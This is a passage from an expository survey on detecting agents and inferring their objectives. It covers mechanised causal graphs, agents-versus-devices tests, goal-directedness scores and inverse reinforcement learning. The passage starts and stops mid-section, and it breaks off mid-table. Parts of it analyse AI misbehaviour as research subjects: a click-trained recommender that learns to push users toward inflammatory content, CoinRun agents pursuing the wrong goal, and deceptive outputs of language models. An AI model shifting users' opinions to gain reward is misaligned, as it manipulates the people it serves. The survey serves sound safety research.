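Tom Everitt, who worked on both papers, replied that the division arises naturally from a repeated game. For example, suppose a program repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines and receives a payout. Its policy in the second round depends on which machine it chose in the first round and what it won. That payout depended on the machine's odds, so the odds influence the second policy through the first payout. If we leave the first round's choice and payout out of the graph, this path becomes a direct arrow from the odds to the policy. Merging the two rounds then gives a mechanised graph with the odds and the policy as mechanism variables.

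This is a good answer for systems that learn over many rounds. In such systems, the experimenter can also measure a mechanism variable by watching many rounds after learning has settled and counting how often the mouse goes each way. For a system that makes only one decision, the experimenter still has to decide what would count as its policy and how it could learn of a change.

### The mouse's best choice

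If the mouse goes right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It can reach the right-hand square and find the cheese there, or it can slip to the left-hand square when the cheese happens to be on the left. The probability of getting the cheese is therefore

$$P(U = 1 \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

and if it goes left the probability is 0.30. The other rows of the table show what happens when the experimenter changes the ice or the cheese.

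| $p$ (moves as chosen) | $q$ (cheese on right) | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

When $p$ is 0.25, the floor is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is still more likely to be on the right, so the mouse should set off to the left and slide to the right.

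The advantage of going right over going left is $(2p - 1)(2q - 1)$, so the best choice changes only when $p$ or $q$ crosses one half. An experimenter who lowered $q$ from 0.9 to 0.6 would see no change in the mouse's policy, and might wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't care where the cheese is. The exact point at which a policy switches can also reveal what an agent believes, and *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses this.

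### Finding the links

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm finds the arrows in the causal graph. It holds all but two variables fixed by intervention, changes one of the two, and checks whether the other responds. It repeats this for every pair, in both directions and for every combination of settings.

Other variables have to stay fixed because an effect could otherwise pass through them. Suppose a keeper notices where the mouse usually slides and puts the cheese there. Making the floor more slippery would then change where the cheese tends to be, and the mouse's policy might change for that reason alone. The experimenter therefore holds $q$ fixed while changing $p$ to test whether the mouse responds to the ice directly.

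For the mouse without a keeper, the algorithm finds seven arrows. Two run from the choice to the position and from the position to the result. Three run from the mechanism variables to their object-level variables, one for each pair. The last two run from $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$, because the mouse's policy changes with both the ice and the cheese. No arrow runs the other way, since forcing the mouse to go left every time wouldn't change how slippery the floor is.

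So far, the ice and the cheese look equally important to the mouse. To find out which one the mouse cares about for its own sake, the algorithm makes two kinds of cut. A cut changes a variable's rule so that the variable ignores its object-level causes. The mouse has to be able to learn about the cut, so the cut is also a change to a mechanism.

The first cut tests whether the mouse cares about a variable only because of what it leads to. Position leads to cheese, so the experimenter breaks that link, for example by giving the mouse cheese in 90% of rounds wherever it ends up. If $p$ now falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the mouse has no reason to change its policy, because it gets the same amount of cheese either way. The arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ has disappeared, so position was only instrumental. The result $U$ has no effects in the model to cut, so the mouse still responds to $q$ as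 before.

The second cut tests whether the policy adapts because of the consequences of the choice. The experimenter carries the mouse to the right-hand square in every round, whatever it chooses. If $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse will get much less cheese, but changing its choice wouldn't help, so it should stop responding to $q$.

| Cut | Change | Cheese before (right / left) | Cheese after (right / left) | Does the policy change? |
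|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese no longer depends on position | $p$ from 0.75 to 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.90 | No |
| None needed after $U$ | $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.70 | Yes |
| Position no longer depends on choice | $q$ from 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.10 / 0.10 | No |

An arrow is terminal if it remains under the first cut but disappears under the second. The arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ is terminal, so the cheese is the mouse's objective.

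The second cut is needed to distinguish the mouse from a robot built to set off toward the side where the cheese has most often been. The robot's policy changes whenever $q$ crosses one half, just like the mouse's. But if the experimenter carries the robot to the right-hand square every time, it still changes direction when the cheese moves, even though this achieves nothing, so the algorithm doesn't mark the arrow as terminal. A real mouse might also keep heading for the cheese out of habit while being carried, and the algorithm would then treat it like the robot.

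### From links to agents

The second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism. It is a utility, meaning something an agent values for its own sake, if a terminal arrow runs out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. In the mouse example, $D$ is a decision, $U$ is a utility and $X$ is a chance variable. Decisions and utilities joined by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. If there are no terminal arrows, the system contains no agents, and the result is an ordinary causal graph.

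These labels depend on which variables the experimenter includes, because the algorithm can only identify an objective that is in the model. If the model left out the cheese, no variable would come after the mouse's position, so the algorithm would label the position as the mouse's objective.

A mechanised graph can also show influences that don't appear in a graph of object-level variables. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding a recommendation algorithm for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so that it wouldn't shift users' opinions to get more clicks. In the object-level graph, the altered opinions don't affect the reward, so the system seems to have no reason to change them.

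Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the model of the user came from. Developers commonly build it from records of what past users clicked on. If people began to react differently to recommended content, the records would change, then the predictions, then the recommendations. The mechanised graph contains this path, from the way opinions respond to content, through the rule for predicting clicks, to the system's policy. The recommender therefore adapts to how it influences people, which the proposal was meant to prevent. Kenton and colleagues say we can trust an analysis based on the simpler graph only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision variables.

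### What the theorem assumes

According to Theorem 1 of *Discovering Agents*, running the two algorithms one after the other recovers the real system's true graph if the system satisfies five assumptions. The recovered graph labels every decision, utility and chance variable correctly and assigns each decision to the right agent.

Part of the proof shows why the method detects an agent whenever its decision can affect something it values. The experimenter arranges the mechanisms so that the agent gets what it values if it chooses option 1 and not if it chooses option 0, and the agent picks option 1. The experimenter then reverses the utility's mechanism so that only option 0 gives the agent what it values, and the agent switches. This switch reveals the arrow from the utility's mechanism to the policy.

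This method relies on Assumption 5, that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, including not at all. The assumption guarantees that the experiment needed to reveal an agent is possible. If the experimenter could vary $q$ only between 0.6 and 0.9, the experiments would never reveal the mouse's interest in cheese.

The test also requires every agent to choose the best policy in every situation the experimenter creates, given what other agents do (Assumption 2). This lets the experimenter treat a lack of response as evidence that the agent doesn't care. Real learning systems often don't meet this requirement. DreamerV2 didn't adapt when the reward at T1 fell, so a strict application of the test would have missed its interest in reward. MacDermott and colleagues suggest treating adaptation as a matter of degree, by measuring how quickly and how well a system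 adjusts and how many kinds of change it can handle.

Assumption 3 is that an agent always breaks ties in the same way, so any change in its policy has a reason. When the experimenter carries the mouse to the right-hand square every time, both choices are equally good, and a mouse that chose at random might happen to go right before the cheese moved and left afterwards.

Assumption 1 requires that every agent have at least one decision that affects something it values, and that different agents have separate decisions and utilities. The algorithms can then count the agents. If a robot helps a person and both value exactly the same outcome, the second algorithm wrongly merges them into a single agent.

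The second algorithm can also miss an agent entirely. Suppose a restaurant reviewer's ratings affect only a waiter's pay, while the waiter's service affects the reviewer's dinner. If the waiter works harder after learning that the reviewer is strict, the reviewer's policy has improved the dinner, although no single rating does. The algorithm would label both the rating and the dinner as chance variables, so it would miss the reviewer.

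Under Assumption 4, only decisions have terminal arrows running into their mechanisms. The proof uses this assumption to rule out false alarms, but it comes close to assuming the definition itself. If something adapts its behavior because of the consequences, the algorithm labels it a decision, and the assumption guarantees that the label is correct. Someone who thinks that a species adapting its fur to the climate is not an agent would reject the assumption, so the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind.

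Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the second algorithm will find a decision, though it may also produce false alarms. The model must include the utility or a variable on the way to it, and that variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behavior. Some change must also make a different policy best, and the agent must be able to respond to that change. These conditions are more realistic for experiments on a real system. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the abstract of the journal version, is more careful than the original abstract and states that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

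Running time is another obstacle. In the forum discussion, zac_kenton estimated that it grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow this way, but the algorithm as written also tries every combination of settings for the variables it holds fixed. With ten variables of two values each, there are 90 ordered pairs and 256 combinations for the other eight variables, so it may need 23,040 comparisons to establish that it hasn't missed an arrow. Whenever a comparison involves a policy, the agent may have to learn the task again. More efficient methods exist, but they usually require further assumptions.

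Kenton and colleagues worked out their examples by reasoning about the graphs and didn't run the procedure on a trained agent. Everitt thought the work's main value was conceptual and that whether practical algorithms exist was "almost irrelevant". On that view, the two cuts are most useful for deciding what would count as evidence of an objective, even if nobody carries out the whole search.

### The intentional stance and a rival test

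The definition builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of different ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we predict it using physics. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. The intentional stance is unhelpful for a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola, and saying that it wants to reach the ground does not.

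Dennett holds that it makes sense to treat something as an agent if doing so helps us predict it. Kenton and colleagues turn his idea that agents act for reasons into a claim about what happens when circumstances change. Describing the rock as wanting to block the pipe correctly predicts its behavior only until the pipe gets wider, whereas a similar description of the firm still works when its customers change. Kenton and colleagues say their definition can be read as either an elaboration of Dennett's intentional stance or an alternative to it.

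Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned Dennett's idea into a calculation that doesn't require any interventions. It compares the two explanations that Langosco and colleagues later used to tell a wrong goal from no goal: a device that follows a fixed rule, and an agent that mostly chooses the best actions for some goal. If $M_d$ and $M_g$ are the average probabilities that the possible devices and the possible agents give to the recorded actions, and both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

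$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. Each possible agent was heading for one of the balloons. Each possible device chose its next move based on its last move and what was directly in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion fixed rules.

| Path | Odds |
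|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Hundreds of millions to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would do | Nearly 100,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route to the magenta one. The blue balloon is hard to reach and the route to it is much longer, so no simple rule explains the path well.

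The answer depends on which goals the observer considers. On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned around before reaching it and went to the green one. The calculation strongly favored an agent if agents could change goals, but if they had to keep the same goal, the odds were about a trillion to 1 in favor of a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

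Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. One is that the test reveals little about a system with very few possible behaviors. Suppose the mouse on ice goes right. There are two possible devices, one that goes right and one that goes left, and two possible goals, getting the cheese and avoiding it. If we treat the two devices as equally likely, and the two goals as equally likely, the mouse's choice has a probability of 1/2 whether it is a device or an agent, so the probability that it is an agent stays at 1/2.

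The other objection is that the test uses only what a system actually does, so it can classify a lucky accident as an agent. It isn't obvious that this would happen with the rock, since "it stays where it is" is a very short description of a device. But it can happen if we treat the rock's size as its output. If there are a thousand possible sizes, the device explanation gives the actual size a probability of 1/1000. If blocking the pipe is one of ten goals the rock might have, and only one size achieves it, the agent explanation gives that size a probability of 1/10. The resulting probability that the rock is an agent is 0.99. Making the pipe wider would expose the mistake, because the rock's size wouldn't change.

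The rival test has an advantage when nobody can change the system's circumstances or the system can no longer learn. Orseau and colleagues mention the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, but the description "it wants to win" is short and predicts the network's moves well. Kenton and colleagues' definition generally doesn't count a policy that no longer learns as an agent by itself.

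An experimenter can also combine the two approaches by applying Orseau and colleagues' calculation to records from changed environments. Suppose the mouse makes the best choice in each of the first four rows of the table of ice and cheese. A device could follow any of 16 rules that assign a choice to each row, so if these rules are equally likely, the device explanation gives the mouse's four choices a probability of 1/16. The agent explanation still gives them 1/2, because a mouse that wants cheese would make these choices. The probability that the mouse is an agent rises from 1/2 to 8/9. Unlike the arrows of a mechanised graph, this calculation provides a measure of confidence, but the experimenter must first list the possible goals and rules and decide how likely each one is.

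## When the agency test gives disputed answers

### Thermostats, rocks and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Since the thermostat doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects, Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But if its designers had known about the rewired heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together pass the test.

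Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on most agents trained by reinforcement learning. If the environment is changed so that moving left takes the agent right, a frozen policy will stay the same, but retraining in the changed environment would produce a different one. So the training process counts as an agent, and the finished policy usually doesn't. They concede that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

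The test can give different verdicts on two physically identical things. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a rock blocks a pipe by accident. If a plumber had picked the rock to fit the pipe, a wider pipe would have led the plumber to pick a bigger rock, so plumber and rock together would pass. That seems reasonable, because only the plumber's rock is that size for a reason, but nobody could tell this by examining the rock. A commenter on Kenton and colleagues' forum summary objected that most people think of agents as physical systems, and would find it strange to call a system combined with its own creation an agent. The commenter suggested a less loaded word, such as "consequentialist".

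### Testing a finished model

The test requires retraining, so an experimenter who has only a finished model that no longer learns can't run it. An experimenter who can retrain gets a new model each time, so the results describe the training process and may not describe the original model.

The CoinRun agents show how far the two can differ. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level ran past coins placed elsewhere, but agents trained with the coin in varied places went for it. The training process therefore responds to where the coin is, and an experimenter who included retraining in the test would probably conclude that the coin is the objective, which would be true of the process but false of the original agents. To find out what a particular frozen policy pursues, the experimenter has to change its environment without retraining it, as in the maze experiments.

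*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a different standard, under which a system is an agent only if the objective behind its behavior is its own. A language model's response depends on its training and its input, so the objective behind a deceptive answer might come entirely from outside the model. The paper's experiments don't rule this out, and according to the paper, no known experiment does. Retraining the model would only confirm that the objective depends on the training. But people's objectives also depend heavily on evolution and upbringing, so an objective can come from outside a system and still be its own.

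### Systems that adapt within a run

An agent with frozen parameters can still adapt. In meta-training, developers train a network on many related tasks so that it learns to identify the current task during each run. Suppose each task is a pair of slot machines with different odds. After training, the agent tries both machines, keeps the results in its latent state and then favors the better one. If an experimenter swaps the odds before a run, the agent comes to favor the other machine with the same parameters.

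Whether the system's policy has changed depends on what we call the policy. The complete rule from past observations to actions is the same as before, but the rule the system follows in the last fifty rounds of the run is different. Calling this later rule the policy fits Kenton and colleagues' treatment of repeated games, in which the odds have a direct arrow to the later policy. The test then also requires much less computation, because each change requires a new run instead of retraining.

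Even a simple system can adapt in this way. A thermostat that runs the heater for a minute and reverses its own output if the room gets colder would cope with the rewired heater without help from its designers, but not with a heater that takes ten minutes to warm up. This supports the proposal by MacDermott and colleagues to treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They borrow a scale from Dennett, on which systems adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. They think language models probably belong at the top of this scale, because people can teach them in the prompt. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* also requires that an agent can represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and it is debatable whether the self-reversing thermostat does.

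An experimenter can describe the change to a language model in words. Suppose a model controls the heating, and its instructions now explain that the "on" command cools the room. If it sends "off" when the room is cold, it may be acting to warm the room, or it may just be matching commands to descriptions. The experimenter can add that a technician will set the temperature by hand whatever the model sends. A model that chose commands only for their effect on the temperature would then have no reason to respond to the change in what "on" does. However, many models might still send the sensible command, and the test, applied strictly, would then not count the temperature as their objective.

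The experimenter can also let the model discover the change for itself. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) includes situations in which an agent's last action had no effect. The agent scores 2 if it recognizes this in its reasoning and adjusts, 1 if it responds appropriately but its reasoning doesn't show that recognition, and 0 if it carries on as though the action had worked. The agency test would treat scores of 1 and 2 alike because it considers only behavior. Neither score measures what the agent wanted the action to achieve.

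### Two agents or one

Many reinforcement-learning systems have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model a single step of such a system. The critic produces a list of scores $Q$, and the actor chooses an action $A$. The action affects the state $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The actor's utility is the critic's score for the chosen action, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is $W = -(R - Y)^2$, which is highest when this score matches the reward.

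Suppose button 1 leads to a reward of 5 and button 2 to a reward of 3. The critic learns the scores 5 and 3, and the actor presses button 1. The experimenter then changes button 1 so that it leads to a reward of 1. If the experimenter holds the critic's scores fixed, the actor keeps pressing button 1. If the critic can learn, and the actor occasionally tries both buttons, the scores become 1 and 3 and the actor switches to button 2.

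The critic's policy responds directly to how actions affect the state, while the actor's policy responds to this only through the critic. One terminal arrow runs from $\tilde Y$ to the actor's policy and another from $\tilde W$ to the critic's. These arrows are not connected, so the algorithm finds two agents.

A coarser description leaves out the critic and includes only the action, the state and the reward. The choice of button now responds directly to the change, and the algorithm finds one agent whose objective is reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. In the forum discussion of their work, zac_kenton expected that this kind of simplification would usually preserve the presence of agency but might change the number of agents. Another commenter preferred to count a single agent even in the detailed description, and treated the critic's estimates as part of the rule for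 choosing actions.

The number of agents matters because a wrong graph can hide what the system is trying to influence. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that one could plausibly draw the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary chance variable. In that graph, the path from the critic's decision to its utility bypasses the state and the reward. Someone using a standard incentive analysis, which looks for variables on such paths, would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the state. But training leads the system to press whichever button produces the more rewarding state.

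The algorithm avoids this mistake by identifying the actor's choice as a decision. But the correct graph with two agents doesn't directly show the incentive either, because the actor seeks only high scores and the critic seeks only accuracy. Kenton and colleagues say that researchers would need a new concept to describe incentives for influence that several agents exert jointly. Until then, the coarser graph is more useful for this question, since it places the state between the system's decision and its objective.

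### One extra link in the recommender

A single arrow between mechanisms can also reverse a safety conclusion. The recommender rewarded for predicted clicks looks safe until we see the path $\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U \to \tilde D$ in the mechanised graph. Here $H_2$ is a user's opinion after seeing the recommended content, $U$ is the predicted clicks and $D$ is the recommendation. This path exists if developers fit the predictor to past users' behavior.

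Suppose an inflammatory article made past users angrier, and they then clicked on six of the next ten items, while users who saw a balanced article clicked on four. A predictor fitted to these records predicts that a similar new user will click on six items after the inflammatory article and four after the balanced one, so the recommender picks the inflammatory article. If the inflammatory article had not changed anyone's opinion, it might have led to only three clicks, and the recommender would have picked the balanced one. The recommendation therefore depends on how articles change opinions, even though the predictor only receives the user's original opinion.

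The arrow from $\tilde H_2$ to $\tilde U$ disappears if the developers instead use a fixed formula, for example one that measures how well an article matches the opinions a user stated at the start. Kenton and colleagues think the original proposal was probably based on a different way of predicting clicks. A forum commenter who redrew much of their graph also accepted that a fixed formula would remove the arrow. The safety conclusion therefore depends on how developers obtain the predictions, which an auditor can check.

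### Merged and missing agents

The algorithms treat a robot and a person who share a utility as one agent, and they miss the restaurant reviewer whose strictness improves the waiter's service. Kenton and colleagues believe the arrows are correct in both cases and only the labels are wrong, so an experimenter who suspects either problem can still learn from the mechanised graph.

The algorithm can merge agents with different goals into one. Suppose a model of a chess game has a single variable for the result instead of a separate payoff for each player. Both players' policies would adapt if the rules for winning changed, so terminal arrows would run from the result's mechanism to both policies. The algorithm would then group the two opponents as a single agent.

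The robot that helps a person doesn't know the person's preferences. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition on what an agent remembers between decisions might separate the robot and the person into two agents. This is plausible, because a single agent with a good memory wouldn't forget its own preferences each time the robot acted.

The restaurant reviewer whose strictness improves the waiter's service illustrates the other problem. The experimenter could fix this one by modeling several weeks. This week's rating then affects next week's service, which affects next week's dinner, so that dinner comes after a decision by the reviewer. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to use their policies in this way.

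### Choosing the variables

The choice of variables affects which one counts as the decision and which counts as the objective. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings.

| Variables in the model | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
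| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If a model leaves out the real decision, the effects of that decision are classified as decisions, much as the mouse's position is classified as a utility when the cheese is left out. The three models don't contradict one another, since it makes sense to speak of choosing a blueprint to get a particular thermometer. But calling a variable a "utility" here means only that no later variable in the model explains the agent's interest in it. For example, the mouse on the ice seems to value cheese for its own sake if the model has no variable for hunger.

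In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that judging any of these conditions requires a prior choice, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. For example, the boundary around a person with a stick could include the stick or leave it out. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be described as having that temperature as its goal.

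Kenton and colleagues' definition of adaptation helps explain the dispute about frozen policies. They count only a change in the rule as adaptation, so a policy that goes left on green and right on yellow isn't adaptive under their definition. It would be adaptive if any change in output counted.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a matter of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes instead that genuine agency requires the highest of three classes of information processing.

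The objection seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but people who use the same frame measure the same speed. Similarly, two experimenters who agree on the variables and on what counts as adaptation should get the same result. It is harder to say which frame they should use. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing the one that best predicts or explains behavior, but leave the question open. They also don't formally define a frame or prove their main claim, so good reasons might still rule out most frames.

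### Reflexes, ants and "proper agents"

Ryan Carey doubted that physical systems come divided into policies and other mechanisms. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant decides to fight because something inside it represents a desire to save its queen. He also asked how accurate, in that case, the ant's beliefs about the battle would have to be.

Besides pointing to repeated games, Tom Everitt answered that people would have evolved different reflexes in a different world. A reflex therefore reflects an agentic decision by evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He said the same of the ant. He contrasted these cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

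The distinction is useful, but it doesn't fully answer Carey. To say that a person adapts within a lifetime, we must still decide which facts about the person make up the policy. The repeated-game answer works best when policies change slowly between rounds, but another forum commenter pointed out that people can change their policy after a single event. Other people may anticipate that change, so events and policies can influence each other within the same round. Language-model agents that revise their plans halfway through a task raise the same difficulty. An experimenter can choose a time span over which the policy is roughly stable, but different choices may give different graphs.

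Even specialists find the division difficult. Langlois and Everitt modelled agents whose actions a human can override, and drew the policy as if it were an object-level variable. According to Kenton and colleagues, this could suggest that the agent sees each override before it decides. In their redrawn graph, the agent's policy adapts to how overrides usually work, but the agent doesn't observe each override when it acts.

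### The cost of retraining

For an agent that learns only in training, most of the computation goes into a new training run for every change. Suppose a model contains one decision and five other variables, each with two possible values and one cause. The theorem assumes that the experimenter can make each of the five copy its cause, do the opposite, or stay fixed at either value. That gives four rules per variable and $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations, each of which needs a newly trained agent. Training a CoinRun agent took 200 million steps, so training 1,024 agents for that long would take about 205 billion. If each variable had two causes, there would be 16 rules per variable and more than a million combinations.

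Testing one suspected objective takes far fewer training runs. The mouse experiment needs four conditions, with the cheese mostly on the right or mostly on the left, and the mouse either moving normally or being carried by the experimenter to the same square every time. If the mouse's policy differs between the two cheese locations only when it moves normally, this is good evidence that the mouse adapts for the sake of the cheese or something the cheese leads to. With ten random seeds per condition to allow for chance, the experiment takes 40 training runs, which is feasible for a small maze agent but not for a large language model.

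No published study since 2022 seems to have run the two algorithms on a trained agent, although a small one would be easy to overlook. Everitt called practical algorithms almost irrelevant, and later said he had put it slightly too strongly. He thought it important that causal experiments could detect agents in principle, but said that no algorithm could yet list all the agents in an environment.

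### Measuring goal-directedness without retraining

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise the agency test because someone has to label the mechanisms by hand and because it gives only a yes-or-no answer. They propose a score for how well a goal predicts a policy's choices, compared with random guessing. For a mouse that sees cheese on the left or right and chooses between the two directions, the score is

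$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{2}\right]$$

Here $S$ is the side the cheese is on, $D$ is the mouse's choice, and $\pi_\beta$ is the policy we would expect of a mouse that pursues the goal $U$ with competence $\beta$. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

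An experimenter can calculate this score for a frozen policy, but must still be able to run other policies in the environment. In a 4-by-10 grid, the score fell as the researchers made an agent's moves more random. The score for the environment's true reward also fell when they enlarged the goal region, because an agent could more easily succeed by accident.

The score can't always distinguish a goal from a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the policy scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. The mouse on the ice would score at least as high for its position as for the cheese, even though cutting the link between the two would show that it cares only about the cheese.

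The score can also change when the environment does. Two almost identical policies can score very differently if they take different first steps and so spend their time in different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those in the agency test might reveal which goals keep predicting behavior after such a change, but they leave this to future work.

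## What choices across environments reveal about rewards and beliefs

Moving the cheese can show that a mouse is heading for it, but not how much more the mouse values cheese than water, or how likely it thought the cheese was to be there. We need to know both to predict its choices in general. An agent's reward function gives each situation a number for how much the agent values it, and its beliefs describe what it expects its actions to lead to. The CoinRun agents didn't pursue the reward they were trained on, so an experimenter can't assume that an agent's reward function matches its training reward and has to infer it from the agent's choices.

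### Many rewards fit one environment

Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal. Suppose a mouse in a corridor with water at the left end and cheese at the right always goes right. It may value cheese at 1 and water at 0.9, or cheese at 1 and water at 0. It may even value both equally, since going right would then be as good as going left.

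Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the full set of possible explanations in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem for an agent that gets a reward $R(s)$ for arriving in state $s$. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy, and $P_a$ the same table for an agent that always takes action $a$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much less a later reward counts. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

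$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. Multiplying by $P_\pi - P_a$ compares following the policy at the next step with taking action $a$ once and then returning to the policy. So a policy is optimal if no single deviation of this kind would increase the expected total reward.

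If we know the environment and the policy, each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the rewards. Together they usually allow many reward functions, always including one that is zero everywhere. Earlier researchers mostly used rules of thumb to pick one, so the agent's behavior alone did not determine their answer.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier work used data from one fixed environment, and that even work with several environments aimed to imitate the agent's behavior in them. Ambiguity about the reward hardly matters for imitation, because a robot can copy the mouse without knowing how much the mouse values water. But it does matter for predicting what the mouse would do in a different corridor.

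### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose the environments by changing where actions lead while keeping the states and their rewards the same. Each new environment adds inequalities that the agent's true reward function has to satisfy.

Suppose the mouse values cheese at 1, an empty room at 0 and water at some unknown $w$ in between. The left door now always leads to water. The right door leads to cheese with probability $p$ and otherwise to the empty room. A mouse that knows these odds goes right if $p$ is greater than $w$. The experimenter starts with $p = 0.5$. If the mouse goes left, $w$ is at least 0.5, so the next experiment uses $p = 0.75$. Each experiment halves the range of possible values for $w$, so ten experiments determine it to within about 0.001. Another decimal place takes three or four more.

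Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

An experimenter with a fixed collection of mazes has less freedom, but can use a greedy method that always picks the maze that looks most informative about the remaining possibilities. Mazes tend to add less information once the mouse has already run others, so the greedy choice is near the best possible selection, up to logarithmic factors. A recorded path rules out fewer reward functions than a complete policy, because it includes the agent's choices only in the states it visited, while a policy includes its choice in every state.

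### What no choice of environments can settle

Some ambiguity about the rewards remains even after every possible experiment. If we multiply all the rewards by a positive number or add the same amount to each, the best policy stays the same in every environment. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are therefore equivalent. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents.

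This is true as long as we only want to predict one agent, but it becomes a limitation when we compare two. If one mouse values water at 0.9 and another at 0.2, relative to cheese at 1, we know how each would trade water against cheese, but not which mouse wants cheese more.

The other remaining case is an agent with the same reward everywhere. Such an agent has no reason to prefer any policy, so it could behave exactly like a cheese-seeker in a thousand mazes. Amin and Singh's definition of success does not require a method to detect this agent. In practice we would rule out indifference after a few mazes, but only because we assume that an indifferent agent would behave more randomly.

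Their rewards belong to states. If actions can also carry rewards, an agent's behavior in one environment leaves another kind of ambiguity, which Cao and colleagues analysed in 2021. They considered agents that choose better actions more often but not always, with a parameter $\lambda$ for how random the choices are. Even if we know $\lambda$ and every choice probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ could be

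$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

for any function $v$ at all. For example, suppose a mouse presses two levers equally often. The left lever leads to room B and the right lever to room C. The mouse may care about neither the levers nor the rooms. Or it may gain 0.9 from pressing the right lever and then lose 1 in room C whatever it does there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss exactly cancels the gain.

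Swapping the rooms separates these explanations. An indifferent mouse still presses the levers equally often. For the other mouse, the right lever is now worth 0.9 and the left lever $-0.9$, so with $\lambda = 1$ it presses the right lever 86% of the time. Cao and colleagues proved that behavior in two environments can determine such rewards up to an added constant, provided the environments' dynamics differ in the right way.

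### Unknown irrationality

All of these methods assume that we know how the agent turns rewards into choices. Without this assumption, the original problem returns in a worse form. Each of these mice would go to the cheese in every maze:

| How the mouse chooses | What it values |
|---|---|
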